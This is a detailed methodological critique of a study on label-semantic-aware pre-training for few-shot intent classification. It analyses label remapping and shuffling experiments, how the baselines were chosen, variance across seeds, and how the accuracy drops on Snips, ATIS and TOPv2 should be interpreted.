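| Snips | 7 | 1,854 |
| TOPv2 reminder | 9 | 133,496 |
| ATIS | 20 | about 9 × 10¹⁷ |

With two classes, the only possible renaming swaps the labels. With four, researchers can practically test all nine renamings. For datasets with more classes, they have to use a sample of renamings, which can differ a lot in difficulty.

Some remappings are worse than others, partly because some class names are close in meaning. If the ATIS classes "flight" and "flight time" exchange names, each new name still partly fits its requests, which wouldn't happen if "flight" exchanged names with "meal". Moving every name one place down an alphabetical list would produce a valid derangement, but a poor one for ATIS, because many classes would get the name of a closely related class.

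Unequal class sizes add to the variation. If a class makes up 70 percent of the test set and its accuracy falls by 50 points after the renaming, that class alone lowers overall accuracy by 35 points. The same fall in a class with one percent of the requests would lower it by half a point. Most ATIS requests are for flights, so the ATIS result depends heavily on which name the flight class receives, and that name may belong to a class so rare that the model has hardly seen it in training. Reporting average per-class accuracy alongside overall accuracy would help to reveal this effect.

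Repeating the fine-tuning with the same renaming does not solve the problem. If a researcher draws *m* renamings and fine-tunes *s* times with each, the variance of the average accuracy is

σ²(renaming)/*m* + σ²(run)/(*ms*)

Here σ²(renaming) is the variance between renamings and σ²(run) is the variance between runs with the same renaming. More runs per renaming reduce only the second term. For a fixed total number of runs, it is best to use a new renaming for each one, as Ma and colleagues did in their ten runs.

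Mueller and colleagues do not state how many renamings they used across their five fine-tuning runs. The instructions for the released code, Amazon Science's *Label Semantic Aware Pre-training for Goal-oriented Dialogue*, cover data preparation, secondary pre-training and few-shot evaluation, but not renaming. If all five runs shared one renaming, the spread of their results would not show how much the result depends on the choice of renaming. This is a bigger concern for ATIS than for Snips.

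Drawing many renamings also makes it possible to test whether the label names affect the model's performance. If they did not, one run with the original names and 19 runs with different renamings would be interchangeable. Ignoring ties, the run with the original names would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring best.

### Other replacement names

Swapping label names within the dataset removes the help that a suitable name gives and adds a conflict with what the model already associates with the new name. Other kinds of replacement can separate these two effects.

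| Replacement | New name for "Book flight" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another class's name | Get weather | How much do the lost help and the conflict cost together? |
| Unrelated real word | Lake | How much does a suitable name help, compared with a familiar but irrelevant one? |
| Meaningless string | dax wug | How well can the model learn the task when it also has to learn to write the names? |
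| Synonym | Reserve plane | Does the model's knowledge extend beyond the exact wording? |

Suppose a model scores 90 percent with the original names, 75 with unrelated words and 65 with exchanged names. Of the 25-point drop, 15 points would come from losing suitable names and 10 from the conflict. Mueller and colleagues tested only exchanged names, so their results do not separate the two effects. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) uses a similar comparison to test whether a model treats exchanged names as a simple relabeling. If the model did, its internal predictions should look the same with exchanged names as with unrelated words.

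Names with no relevant associations are hard to find. Ma and colleagues used "label 1", "label 2" and so on, which still have an order. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) treats 1 and 0 as natural names for positive and negative reviews, because the researchers expected models to have already learned that connection. For neutral names, they chose pairs such as "foo" and "bar" or "lake" and "river", and tested each pair with the names assigned both ways so that a slight preference for either word would cancel out.

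The choice of unrelated word may not matter much. In preliminary tests, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* found no consistent difference between similar words such as "cat" and "dog", dissimilar ones such as "cake" and "piano", and very common ones such as "the" and "a". Those tests had only two or three classes, however. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion with prompted models, suggests that abstract names become harder to learn when there are many classes. A drop in performance with meaningless names on 20 classes could therefore partly reflect the difficulty of learning 20 new strings.

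Synonyms provide a check on the other replacements. If changing "Book flight" to "Reserve plane" lowered accuracy almost as much as changing it to "Lake", the model would seem to depend more on the label's exact string than on its meaning.

### Renaming only at test time

Fine-tuning a classifier like T5 with the original label names and renaming only the test set tells us almost nothing, though it may seem simpler. *Task Affinity with Maximum Bipartite Matching in Few-Shot Learning* (2021) gives the example of a perfect classifier that labels cats 0 and dogs 1. Swapping the two numbers in the test set reduces the classifier's accuracy to zero, although it still tells cats from dogs perfectly.

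The same holds for any derangement. It changes the correct label for every request, so every answer that was right before is now wrong. LSAP's accuracy of 88.7 percent on 1-shot Snips would fall to at most 11.3 percent, and it would reach that only if all its errors matched the new labels. A more accurate classifier would therefore score lower on this test, whatever it had learned before fine-tuning.

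Renaming at test time makes more sense when the model reads the class names as part of its input. Ma and colleagues used a model that turns each class name into a vector and compares it with the vectors of words in the text. They trained it on one dataset and applied it to another without further training, then replaced the names of three classes with synonyms. When "person" became "individual", the F1 score for recognizing people, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 92.3 to 85.4. The score for places fell from 70.9 to 54.8, while the score for organizations rose from 50.3 to 58.4. This tests whether the model can use a name it has not trained on, not whether it can learn a new name from examples.

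Li and colleagues also renamed classes only at test time, but they explained the change in the model's instructions, for example by telling it to answer "negative" if a film review is positive. Their test measures how well a model follows instructions that conflict with its usual responses. Results without fine-tuning can differ greatly from results after it. When Berdichevsky and colleagues swapped "Y" and "N" on a reasoning task, accuracy was 44.7 percent without fine-tuning and 94.0 percent after fine-tuning on the full training set.

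### Sorting the errors

Accuracy after a renaming shows how often the model gave the new name, but not what it wrote when it was wrong. A wrong answer can be the old name, another name on the list, or text outside the list. Here are some possible answers to a flight request in the four-intent example.

| Answer | Kind of answer | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Get weather | New name | The model learned the renaming |
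| Book flight | Old name | An earlier association, or confusion with alarm requests |
| Play music | Another name on the list | Confusion with weather requests, or a guess |
| Get flight | Outside the list | A blend of the new name and the old one |

Frequent use of the old name is the most direct sign of a prior association. Two models could each label 60 of 100 flight requests correctly but make different errors on the rest. A model that answers "Book flight" to 30 of the other 40 is probably relying on the prior association, while one that spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong names may not have learned the classes well.

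To judge whether the old name is unusually frequent, we compare its share of the errors with the share expected by chance. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong names on the list, the old name would account for 1/(*n* − 1) of them, or about 17 percent on Snips. With two classes, any wrong answer that is on the list must be the old name, so sorting the errors adds no information beyond the accuracy.

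A model can also give an old name because it confused two classes. "Book flight" is now the correct name for alarm requests, so a model that has learned all the new names but mistakes a flight request for an alarm request will answer "Book flight". One check is to count how often the model confuses the same two classes under the original names. Another is to compare several renamings. When "Book flight" moves to a different class, errors from confusing flights with alarms should change to the new name for alarms, while errors from the earlier association should remain "Book flight". An overused name like "SearchCreativeWork" also requires comparing how often the model gives it for requests that originally had that name and how often for other requests.

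Answers outside the list should be separated by type, not just counted together. A blend such as "Get flight" suggests that the old name still has some influence, while unrelated text suggests that the model has not learned the answer format. If the replacement names are unrelated words or meaningless strings, the old names are no longer on the list, so the scoring program should check for them first. Otherwise it will count answers that use an old name, which are the most informative errors, as unrecognized text.

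Mueller and colleagues published tables showing which classes plain T5 and LSAP confused on 1-shot Snips, but only for the original names. For the renamed data they report only the changes in accuracy, so it is unknown how often their models reverted to the original names.

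## Running the test across few-shot sizes

Mueller and colleagues tested the two corruptions separately and together on Snips, ATIS and the two TOPv2 domains. They repeated each test with up to six amounts of fine-tuning data, which makes it possible to check whether associations from pre-training matter most when the model has few examples.

### The eight conditions

LSAP can be pre-trained with intact or shuffled labels and evaluated with original or remapped labels, which gives four conditions. Plain T5 and the utterance-only control have no pre-training labels to shuffle, so each adds two conditions. The table shows accuracy in each condition on 1-shot Snips.

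| Model | Pre-training labels | Original evaluation labels | Remapped evaluation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain T5 | None | 71.1 | 53.1 |
| Utterance-only control | None | 74.9 | 53.3 |
| LSAP | Intact | 88.7 | 65.1 |
| LSAP | Shuffled | 46.3 | 48.1 |

Mueller and colleagues give accuracies only for the three conditions without corruption. The other five figures come from subtracting each drop they report from a chosen baseline (discussed below).

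Testing eight conditions at six few-shot sizes, with five runs of each combination, takes 240 fine-tuning runs for Snips. With the usual number of passes, all 240 runs together train on about 108,000 sentences, counting repeats, far fewer than the about 4.1 million used in a single round of secondary pre-training.

### Nested training sets

Mueller and colleagues drew their few-shot sets at random for *k* = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. On Snips, this gives training sets of 7, 14, 28, 56, 112 and 224 sentences. Some ATIS classes have too few sentences to fill the larger sets, so those sets are less balanced. The two TOPv2 domains have only 494 and 177 training sentences, and their few-shot tests stop at *k* = 8.

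Each few-shot set includes all the sentences in the smaller sets. An easy way to do this is to shuffle each class's sentences once and take the first *k*. If the sets were drawn independently, accuracy might rise from 1-shot to 2-shot just because the second draw contained clearer sentences. With nested sets, the 2-shot set keeps the seven 1-shot sentences and adds seven more, so any change in accuracy comes from the added sentences or from randomness in training.

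The disadvantage is that one unusual example can affect the results at several sizes. An odd sentence for "Play music" is the only example of that class at 1 shot and half of the examples at 2 shots, though it hardly matters by 32 shots. The six results for one condition are therefore not six independent tests.

The number of passes doubles each time the set halves, so a smaller set gives the model less varied examples but the same amount of training. On Snips, each class name is the correct output 64 times at every size, whether the model sees one sentence 64 times or 32 sentences twice each. A large drop at 1 shot is therefore not due to less practice writing the new names.

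The few-shot script from Amazon Science reads a test file and one training file for each few-shot size. To run it on remapped labels, a researcher would only need copies of these files with the labels renamed.

### What the five seeds vary

The five runs behind each average differ in their random seed. Since T5 needs no new output layer, the seed probably affects only the order of the training sentences and which parts of the network dropout randomly switches off during training. It doesn't change which sentences the model trains on.

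The choice of sentences may well matter more. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) measured the effect of several random choices on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, using seven datasets that included Snips. The study varied one choice in ten ways while holding the others fixed, and repeated this for 100 settings of the others. A score above zero means the choice caused more variation than all the others combined. Selecting which sentences to label scored 0.34 on average, and splitting the data into training and test sets scored 0.52. The order of the sentences scored −0.14 on datasets with more than two classes. These models had 1,000 labeled sentences, and which sentences are selected probably matters even more with one per class.

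Mueller and colleagues redrew the 1-shot sets five times for the uncorrupted models. Label denoising remained the best method on both Snips and ATIS, though the ATIS results varied more and the span denoising version of LSAP no longer beat the utterance-only control. They don't describe doing the same for the corrupted conditions.

### Results on Snips and ATIS

The next two tables show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at each size. For plain T5 and the utterance-only control, the baseline is probably the same model with the original names. For the three LSAP conditions, the baseline is intact LSAP with the original names.

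**Snips**

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain T5, remapped | −18.0 | −9.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Utterance-only control, remapped | −21.6 | −11.9 | −7.8 | −2.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| LSAP, remapped | −23.6 | −9.4 | −1.8 | −1.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| LSAP, shuffled | −42.4 | −27.0 | −15.7 | −14.2 | −17.4 | −14.1 |
| LSAP, shuffled and remapped | −40.6 | −31.9 | −17.9 | −10.6 | −15.4 | −8.9 |

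Remapping lowers LSAP's accuracy by 23.6 points with one example per class, but by only 1.8 points with four. At 32 shots the drop is 0.2 points, or between one and two of the 700 test requests, so the model has learned the exchanged names almost as well as the original ones.

Shuffling the pre-training labels lowers the score by 42.4 points at 1 shot and still lowers it by 14.1 points at 32 shots. At 32 shots, the shuffled model has trained on 224 correctly labeled sentences and scores 83.2 percent, while plain T5 scores 89.5 percent with 28 sentences.

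**ATIS**

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain T5, remapped | −17.2 | −25.2 | −7.0 | −6.2 | −9.0 | −5.8 |
| Utterance-only control, remapped | −41.1 | −29.7 | −9.7 | −7.9 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| LSAP, remapped | −35.7 | −29.6 | −10.6 | −6.9 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
| LSAP, shuffled | −35.4 | −19.5 | −17.6 | −15.4 | −8.8 | −9.0 |
| LSAP, shuffled and remapped | −41.8 | −30.4 | −36.0 | −28.0 | −21.7 | −16.7 |

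On ATIS, the two corruptions lower LSAP's performance by about the same amount at 1 shot. Remapping lowers it more at 2 shots, and shuffling lowers it more from 4 shots on. LSAP needs more shots to recover from remapping on ATIS than on Snips. Its drop on ATIS is 10.6 points at 4 shots and 2.8 at 32. With both corruptions combined, the drop at 32 shots is still 16.7 points, compared with 8.9 on Snips.

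### Results on the TOPv2 domains

The table gives the drops at the smallest and largest few-shot sizes for the reminder and weather domains, using the same baselines.

| Condition | Reminder, 1 | Reminder, 8 | Weather, 1 | Weather, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain T5, remapped | −13.3 | −21.6 | −7.2 | −10.1 |
| Utterance-only control, remapped | −25.2 | −17.2 | −19.5 | −13.6 |
| LSAP, remapped | −38.6 | −16.9 | −34.3 | −8.7 |
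| LSAP, shuffled | −44.5 | −20.0 | −43.4 | −17.0 |
| LSAP, shuffled and remapped | −53.4 | −23.2 | −37.1 | −18.4 |

Mueller and colleagues describe the drops on TOPv2 as much larger than those on Snips and ATIS. For remapped LSAP, this is true at 4 shots but not at 1 shot. At 4 shots, the drops are 28.2 points on reminder and 19.7 on weather, compared with 10.6 on ATIS and 1.8 on Snips. At 1 shot, the ATIS drop of 35.7 points is between the two TOPv2 drops.

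The paper gives two different accounts of which pre-training format is most sensitive to associations between utterances and labels. According to the main text, label denoising seems the most sensitive. However, an appendix reports larger drops after remapping for the intent classification format, without giving the figures.

### Which baseline each drop uses

In their results captions, Mueller and colleagues describe all differences as relative to LSAP, but this is hard to believe for plain T5. LSAP scored 72.7 percent on 1-shot weather, so a difference of −7.2 would put remapped T5 at 65.5 percent. Plain T5 scored only 53.2 percent with the original names, so giving the classes the wrong names would have improved its accuracy by 12.3 points.

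Under the same reading, remapping would raise plain T5's 1-shot accuracy from 45.8 to 51.5 percent on ATIS and from 51.9 to 55.7 percent on reminder. It would make almost no difference on Snips. This would contradict the researchers' conclusion that performance falls considerably under the corruptions. The baseline for plain T5 is more likely plain T5 itself, which would mean its 1-shot weather accuracy fell from 53.2 to 46.0 percent. The same presumably applies to the utterance-only control.

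The 41.8-point drop for LSAP with both corruptions on 1-shot ATIS must be measured from intact LSAP. Shuffled LSAP with the original label names scores 33.3 percent there, so subtracting 41.8 points from that score would give an accuracy of −8.5 percent. The result would also be negative on both TOPv2 domains.

A comment in the appendix supports this. Mueller and colleagues write that remapping caused large drops in the shuffled model on ATIS and reminder, but that the differences on Snips and weather tend to be "positive or closer to 0". Every printed difference for the doubly corrupted model is negative, so the comment matches the results only if they compared this model with the shuffled model that kept the original names. On 1-shot tests, that comparison gives +1.8 points on Snips and +6.3 on weather, but −6.4 on ATIS and −8.9 on reminder.

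These baselines are inferred from the numbers, and any comparison between LSAP and plain T5 under remapping depends on them. The drops for remapped and shuffled LSAP can be measured without them, since intact LSAP is the natural baseline for both.

### Where the pattern breaks

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drops shrink as the number of examples grows. Across the four datasets and five corrupted conditions, the drop shrinks in 62 of the 80 steps from one size to the next, though several of the exceptions are large.

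The accuracy drop from shuffling on Snips changes little from 4 to 32 shots, at 15.7, 14.2, 17.4 and 14.1 points. With the extra examples, the shuffled model's accuracy rises from 77.8 to 83.2 percent. Intact LSAP also improves, from 93.5 to 97.3 percent, so the gap narrows by only 1.6 points.

For plain T5 on reminder, the remapping drop grows from 13.3 points at 1 shot to 16.1 at 2 shots and 25.8 at 4, then falls to 21.6 at 8. The overall increase may be partly because low accuracy leaves less room for a drop. As a share of the original accuracy, the drop is 26 percent at 1, 2 and 8 shots and 36 percent at 4, so it is no smaller at 8 shots than at 1.

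For plain T5 on ATIS, low starting accuracy better explains why the drop grows from 17.2 points at 1 shot to 25.2 at 2. Accuracy with the original names also rises, from 45.8 to 78.7 percent, so the drop as a share of that accuracy falls from 38 to 32 percent.

Other exceptions look like noise. On weather, plain T5 loses 7.2, 20.9, 1.4 and 10.1 points at the four sizes, a pattern that is hard to explain. On Snips, the drop grows between 8 and 16 shots for plain T5, shuffled LSAP and LSAP with both corruptions. If all the conditions used the same 16-shot set, a few unhelpful sentences in it could have affected all three.

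### How noisy the results are

The uncorrupted models vary much less across runs on 1-shot Snips than on 1-shot ATIS. Mueller and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.5 points for LSAP and 2.2 for plain T5 on Snips, compared with 14.3 and 18.2 on ATIS.

With five runs, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.78 × SD/√5 on each side of the average. LSAP averages 88.7 percent (±1.9 points) on 1-shot Snips and 68.7 percent (±17.8 points) on 1-shot ATIS. Both intervals reflect only the randomness of fine-tuning on one set of sentences.

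The paper doesn't give standard deviations for any corrupted condition, although the released script can plot them and test differences for significance. We can estimate rough intervals by assuming that each corrupted model varied as much as the uncorrupted one and that the runs were independent. LSAP's remapping drop on 1-shot ATIS is then about 35.7 ± 21 points, a wide interval that excludes zero. Plain T5's is about 17.2 ± 27, so that drop could be due to chance. On Snips, LSAP's drop would be 23.6 ± 2.2. The true interval may be wider, because a model learning unfamiliar names from seven sentences could easily vary more than one with suitable names.

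The printed 1-shot average on ATIS also conflicts with the note in which Mueller and colleagues explain the high standard deviation. The note lists three runs above 80 percent, one at 76.9 and one at 60. These runs must average at least 75.4 percent, but the printed average is 68.7. For that average to be right, the worst run would have to score below 27 percent instead of 60. The note may describe a different set of runs, or the table may contain an error. The discrepancy of at least 6.7 points is several times LSAP's 1.8-point lead over the utterance-only control on this test. LSAP's standard deviation of 7.9 at 8 shots also looks odd between 2.5 at 4 shots and 0.7 at 16, and may have a misplaced decimal point.

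Other fine-tuning studies find that the noise depends heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 (a standard deviation of 3.6 points) over five seeds on COPA, a small test of reasoning about causes and effects. On QQP, a much larger set of paired questions, the standard deviation was below 0.3. The spread measured on Snips therefore can't be used to estimate the missing spread on ATIS or TOPv2.

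The finite test set adds uncertainty that more runs cannot remove. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For LSAP at 1 shot, this is 1.2 points on the 700 Snips requests and 3.7 points on the 148 weather requests. Variation between training runs can be larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with new seeds and found that the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggested.

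Even so, 98 of the 100 reported score changes are negative. These changes are not independent, because the conditions share training sentences, test requests and perhaps renamings, but chance differences between runs would not produce such a consistent pattern. The noise matters more when comparing one drop with another, such as LSAP's drops on 1-shot ATIS of 35.4 points from shuffling and 35.7 points from remapping.

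### What a repeat should report

A repeat should use the same seeds for the corrupted and uncorrupted versions and calculate the drop separately for each seed. If *A* and *B* are the two accuracies for a seed, the variance of the average drop over *n* seeds is

(Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*))/*n*

Pairing therefore helps when a seed that is good for one version tends to be good for the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in an economic simulation, which made the intervals much narrower. The correlation could be lower here, because remapping makes the model learn different outputs from the same sentences. The correlation is worth reporting, as Miller recommends for comparisons between models.

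Miller also recommends pairing by question, which for this test means recording whether each version classified each request correctly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing by question and averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

Five seeds are few for a formal test. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a sign-flip test, which assumes that if the change had no effect, each seed's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. With three seeds, all the differences would then have the same sign one time in four, so the test cannot reach the usual 5 percent threshold. Du suggests that five or more seeds give reasonable power, but with five, the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so a two-sided test needs at least six. A one-sided test can reach 0.031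 with five seeds and would be reasonable here because the prediction is that accuracy falls.

Du also included a control in which the two versions were identical and had the same seeds. The differences were necessarily zero, so the control couldn't measure noise. Running the uncorrupted model twice with different seeds, as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, would show how large a drop can result from changing the seed alone.

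Many more runs would be useful for 1-shot ATIS. If both versions have a standard deviation of 14.3 points, estimating the drop to within 5 points takes about 63 independent runs of each, or about half as many if the runs are paired with a correlation of 0.5. Pecher and colleagues found that the selection of sentences matters a lot, so the extra runs should also use new few-shot sets, with the same set for both versions in each pair. Each new set can remain nested across the six sizes. If computing time is short, using more training sets means using fewer test examples for each. *FLEX* (2021) works out this trade-off for a fixed budget of GPU hours.

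New runs should also use new renamings, for the reasons given earlier. New shuffles take more compute but are at least as important. Mueller and colleagues mention random seeds only for fine-tuning, so all their results for shuffled LSAP probably come from one shuffled model. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) warn in *The MultiBERTs* that results from a single pre-trained model may not hold for the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, so that other researchers could check whether results hold across versions. Each version took two million updates on batches of 256 text sequences, about 125 times as many sequences as one round of LSAP's secondary pre-training. Training five shuffled and five intact versions of LSAP would be modest by comparison. The intact versions are needed because repeating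 only the shuffle would leave every result dependent on a single intact model.

Sellam and colleagues also give a method for calculating an interval from such data. It resamples both the pre-trained models and the test examples with replacement, then recalculates the average result. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on the particular models and test examples. The resampling can keep intact and shuffled versions with the same pre-training seed together as pairs.

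The report should state what each interval covers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which studies whether one model can pass on traits to another through seemingly unrelated data, gives 95 percent intervals over five fine-tuning seeds. It explains that the seed changes the starting weights of the trained part and the order of the data, but not the dataset itself. The researchers did not correct the individual intervals for the number of comparisons, so they base their claims on whether the effect appears broadly across models and tasks. The same caution applies to a grid with 100 drops.

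The report should give the absolute accuracy of every run in every condition, alongside the drops. Readers could then calculate any difference they need without guessing the baseline from an impossible accuracy of −8.5 percent.

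## Working out what a drop shows

Mueller and colleagues write, "Significant performance decreases indicate reliance on input-label associations." Because the drops shrink as *k* grows, they also conclude that these associations matter more when training data is scarce. Both conclusions are plausible, but T5 may have learned the association before LSAP training, the corruption may itself lower accuracy, and a ten-point drop does not mean the same thing at every level of accuracy. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below measure each model's remapping drop from that model's own score.

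### Where the association came from

Remapping the labels lowers LSAP's 1-shot accuracy on Snips by 23.6 points. It lowers plain T5's by 18.0 points, about three-quarters as much, even though T5 never had a secondary stage with labels. The secondary stage therefore accounts for the other 5.6 points of LSAP's drop. T5's drop is not surprising, since the web pages it was pre-trained on contained a great deal about music, books and weather.

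The utterance-only control narrows the source further. The table gives the 1-shot remapping drops in points.

| Dataset | Plain T5 | Utterance-only control | LSAP | LSAP's extra over plain T5 | LSAP's extra over control | Rough standard error of the extra over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snips | 18.0 | 21.6 | 23.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| ATIS | 17.2 | 41.1 | 35.7 | 18.5 | −5.4 | 9.5 |
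| TOPv2 reminder | 13.3 | 25.2 | 38.6 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 3.5 |
| TOPv2 weather | 7.2 | 19.5 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 14.8 | 2.5 |

Comparing two drops involves four averages of five runs each. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores across runs, and remapping leaves them unchanged, the standard error of the difference between the drops is √((2*s*₁² + 2*s*₂²)/5). This covers only the randomness of fine-tuning, so the true uncertainty is larger.

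The control loses more than plain T5 on all four datasets, even though its secondary stage contained no labels. Label names consist of ordinary words, so a model can learn from utterances alone that "airfare" is related to questions about ticket prices. The control also starts from a higher accuracy than plain T5, so it can fall further. On ATIS, training on the utterances alone is enough to explain LSAP's extra drop, and on Snips the remaining 2.0 points are well within the noise.

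In the two TOPv2 domains, by contrast, about half of LSAP's extra drop remains after subtracting the control's, and this remainder is several times the standard error. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the labels in LSAP's secondary stage strengthened the association. However, the control and LSAP trained in different formats, which could explain part of the difference. The span denoising version of LSAP would be the right comparison, but Mueller and colleagues report no remapping drops for it.

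Intermediate training can matter much more than it seems to on Snips. Ma and colleagues compared their name-finding model, which reads the class names, with a similar model that doesn't. After intermediate training on a large labeled dataset, the first model led by 21.5 points (69.0 to 47.5) on news text with one example per class. Without that training, it led by 1.7 points (10.7 to 9.0), so the original pre-training alone had given it little ability to use the names.

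*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model that matches images with text, tested on a dataset of 200 bird species. The text contained a species name and a list of attributes. The original model already depended on the names, since swapping them lowered its accuracy from 86.3 to 0.1 percent. The same swap lowered accuracy by 89.3 to 91.3 points in three fine-tuned versions. Swapping the attributes lowered accuracy by 9.8 points in the original model and by at most 4.1 points in the fine-tuned versions, so fine-tuning had reduced sensitivity to attributes. Without a test of the original model, the results might suggest that fine-tuning had created the dependence on names, and they would not show the reduced sensitivity to attributes.

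A small extra drop also needs a check for unusual classes. The 5.6 points on Snips are about 39 of the 700 test requests, and each class has 100, so a single class with an awkward new name could produce the whole difference. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* handles this kind of problem by resampling whole labels as well as using paired tests, and it corrects for the number of comparisons. For Snips, resampling would mean recalculating the extra drop many times from random selections of classes. With only seven classes, the interval would probably be wide.

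### Drops from different starting points

On 1-shot Snips, LSAP starts at 88.7 percent accuracy and plain T5 at 71.1 percent. Because the starting points differ, whether LSAP is more sensitive to the remapping depends on the scale used to measure the drop. Options include percentage points, the share of its accuracy that a model loses, and the change in the odds of a correct answer, which are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. An accuracy of 88.7 percent corresponds to odds of 7.8.

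| Effect of remapping on 1-shot Snips | Plain T5 | LSAP |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | 18.0 | 23.6 |
| Share of accuracy lost | 25 percent | 27 percent |
| Factor by which the odds fall | 2.2 | 4.2 |

LSAP looks about as sensitive as plain T5 when measured by the share lost, but almost twice as sensitive when measured by the odds. The choice of scale also affects conclusions from memory experiments in psychology. *Discourse on measurement* shows that two influences with additive effects on memory strength can seem to interact when the outcome is the probability of recall, because the relationship between strength and probability is curved. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes that some interactions disappear when researchers convert probabilities to an unbounded scale.

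Some comparisons hold on any scale that keeps accuracies in the same order. On the reminder data, remapping lowers LSAP from 69.0 to 30.4 percent and plain T5 from 51.9 to 38.6. LSAP's drop covers the whole range of plain T5's and more, so it is larger on every such scale. The same is true on weather, and also when the utterance-only control replaces plain T5. The claim that LSAP depends more on label names than plain T5 is therefore secure for the TOPv2 domains at 1 shot. On Snips and ATIS, the ranges only partly overlap, so the claim depends on the choice of scale.

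### How much of LSAP's gain survives

A drop shows how much a model loses, but a user may care more about whether LSAP is still better than plain T5 when the names are misleading. The lead after remapping is

lead after remapping = original lead − (LSAP's drop − plain T5's drop)

On 1-shot Snips, this is 17.6 − (23.6 − 18.0) = 12.0 points. However, Mueller and colleagues describe every drop in their captions as relative to LSAP. If that is right, remapped T5 scores 88.7 − 18.0 = 70.7 percent, which is 5.6 points higher than remapped LSAP's 65.1 percent.

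| Dataset | LSAP's lead with original names | Lead after remapping, each drop from the model's own score | Lead after remapping, every drop from LSAP's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snips | 17.6 | 12.0 | −5.6 |
| ATIS | 22.9 | 4.4 | −18.5 |
| TOPv2 reminder | 17.1 | −8.2 | −25.3 |
| TOPv2 weather | 19.5 | −7.6 | −27.1 |

The choice of baseline thus reverses the conclusion on Snips and ATIS. If each model's drop is measured from its own score, about two-thirds of the gain on Snips remains. If every drop is measured from LSAP's score, LSAP's training hurts performance on every dataset. The first reading is much more likely, for the reasons given earlier. On the TOPv2 domains, LSAP falls behind under either reading, so its advantage there depended on the label names.

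Exposure to more requests does not explain the 12.0 points that remain on Snips after remapping, because the utterance-only control then leads plain T5 by only 0.2 points, down from 3.8 with the original names. The remaining points could come from independent information, such as practice in writing complete intent names. With the original names, LSAP also produced fewer answers outside the list than plain T5 did, and this might carry over to new names.

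But correct pairs can teach the model something that still helps after the labels are remapped. Suppose the pre-training data labels "I need to fly to Denver" as "Book flight" and "How much is a ticket to Denver?" as "View airfare". To predict both labels, the model has to distinguish booking a ticket from asking its price. That distinction remains useful if the two classes later exchange names. Some of the lead that remains after remapping may therefore come from the pairing, so that lead doesn't measure the amount of independent information.

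The 5.6 lost points don't measure the rest either, because they include points lost to the conflict that exchanging the names adds. The result also changes quickly with *k*. At 2 shots on Snips, LSAP leads by 11.0 points with the original names and 11.5 with the remapped ones, so remapping doesn't reduce its advantage there.

### Lost benefit and added harm

The shuffling drop on 1-shot Snips is 42.4 points, but LSAP leads the utterance-only control by only 13.8. Losing everything that the labels had added would take LSAP down to the control's 74.9 percent. The shuffled model scores 46.3, so the drop splits into two parts:

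42.4 = (88.7 − 74.9) + (74.9 − 46.3) = 13.8 + 28.6

Of the drop, 13.8 points are lost benefit and 28.6 are added harm. Using plain T5 as the baseline gives a similar split, with 17.6 points of lost benefit and 24.8 of harm. With either baseline, most of the drop is harm from training on mismatched pairs, which teaches the model to disregard the request. The raw drop therefore greatly overstates how much LSAP's advantage depends on the pairing.

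The next table makes the same split at every few-shot size on Snips, using the utterance-only control.

| Examples per class | Shuffling drop | Lost benefit | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 13.8 | 28.6 |
| 2 | 27.0 | 9.2 | 17.8 |
| 4 | 15.7 | 2.3 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 14.2 | 0.4 | 13.8 |
| 16 | 17.4 | 0.5 | 16.9 |
| 32 | 14.1 | 0.4 | 13.7 |

From 8 shots on, LSAP has almost no advantage to lose, so nearly the whole drop is harm. This also explains why the shuffling drop levels off at around 15 points instead of disappearing. The lost benefit shrinks steadily, as the researchers' conclusion predicts. It accounts for only 1.8 of the 35.4 points on 1-shot ATIS, compared with 10.5 of 44.5 on the TOPv2 reminder domain and 11.5 of 43.4 on the TOPv2 weather domain.

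Researchers who study the inner workings of networks have a similar problem. They often measure how important a part of a network is by replacing its output and seeing how much worse the network performs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information the part carried, from spoofing, the harm done when the replacement misleads the rest of the network. They reduce spoofing by searching for the constant replacement that does the least damage. In one test on GPT-2 small, an early language model, the best constant for the median part did only 17.7 percent as much damage as using that part's output from a random other input. Most of the damage from the random substitution, which resembles a label shuffle, was therefore spoofing.

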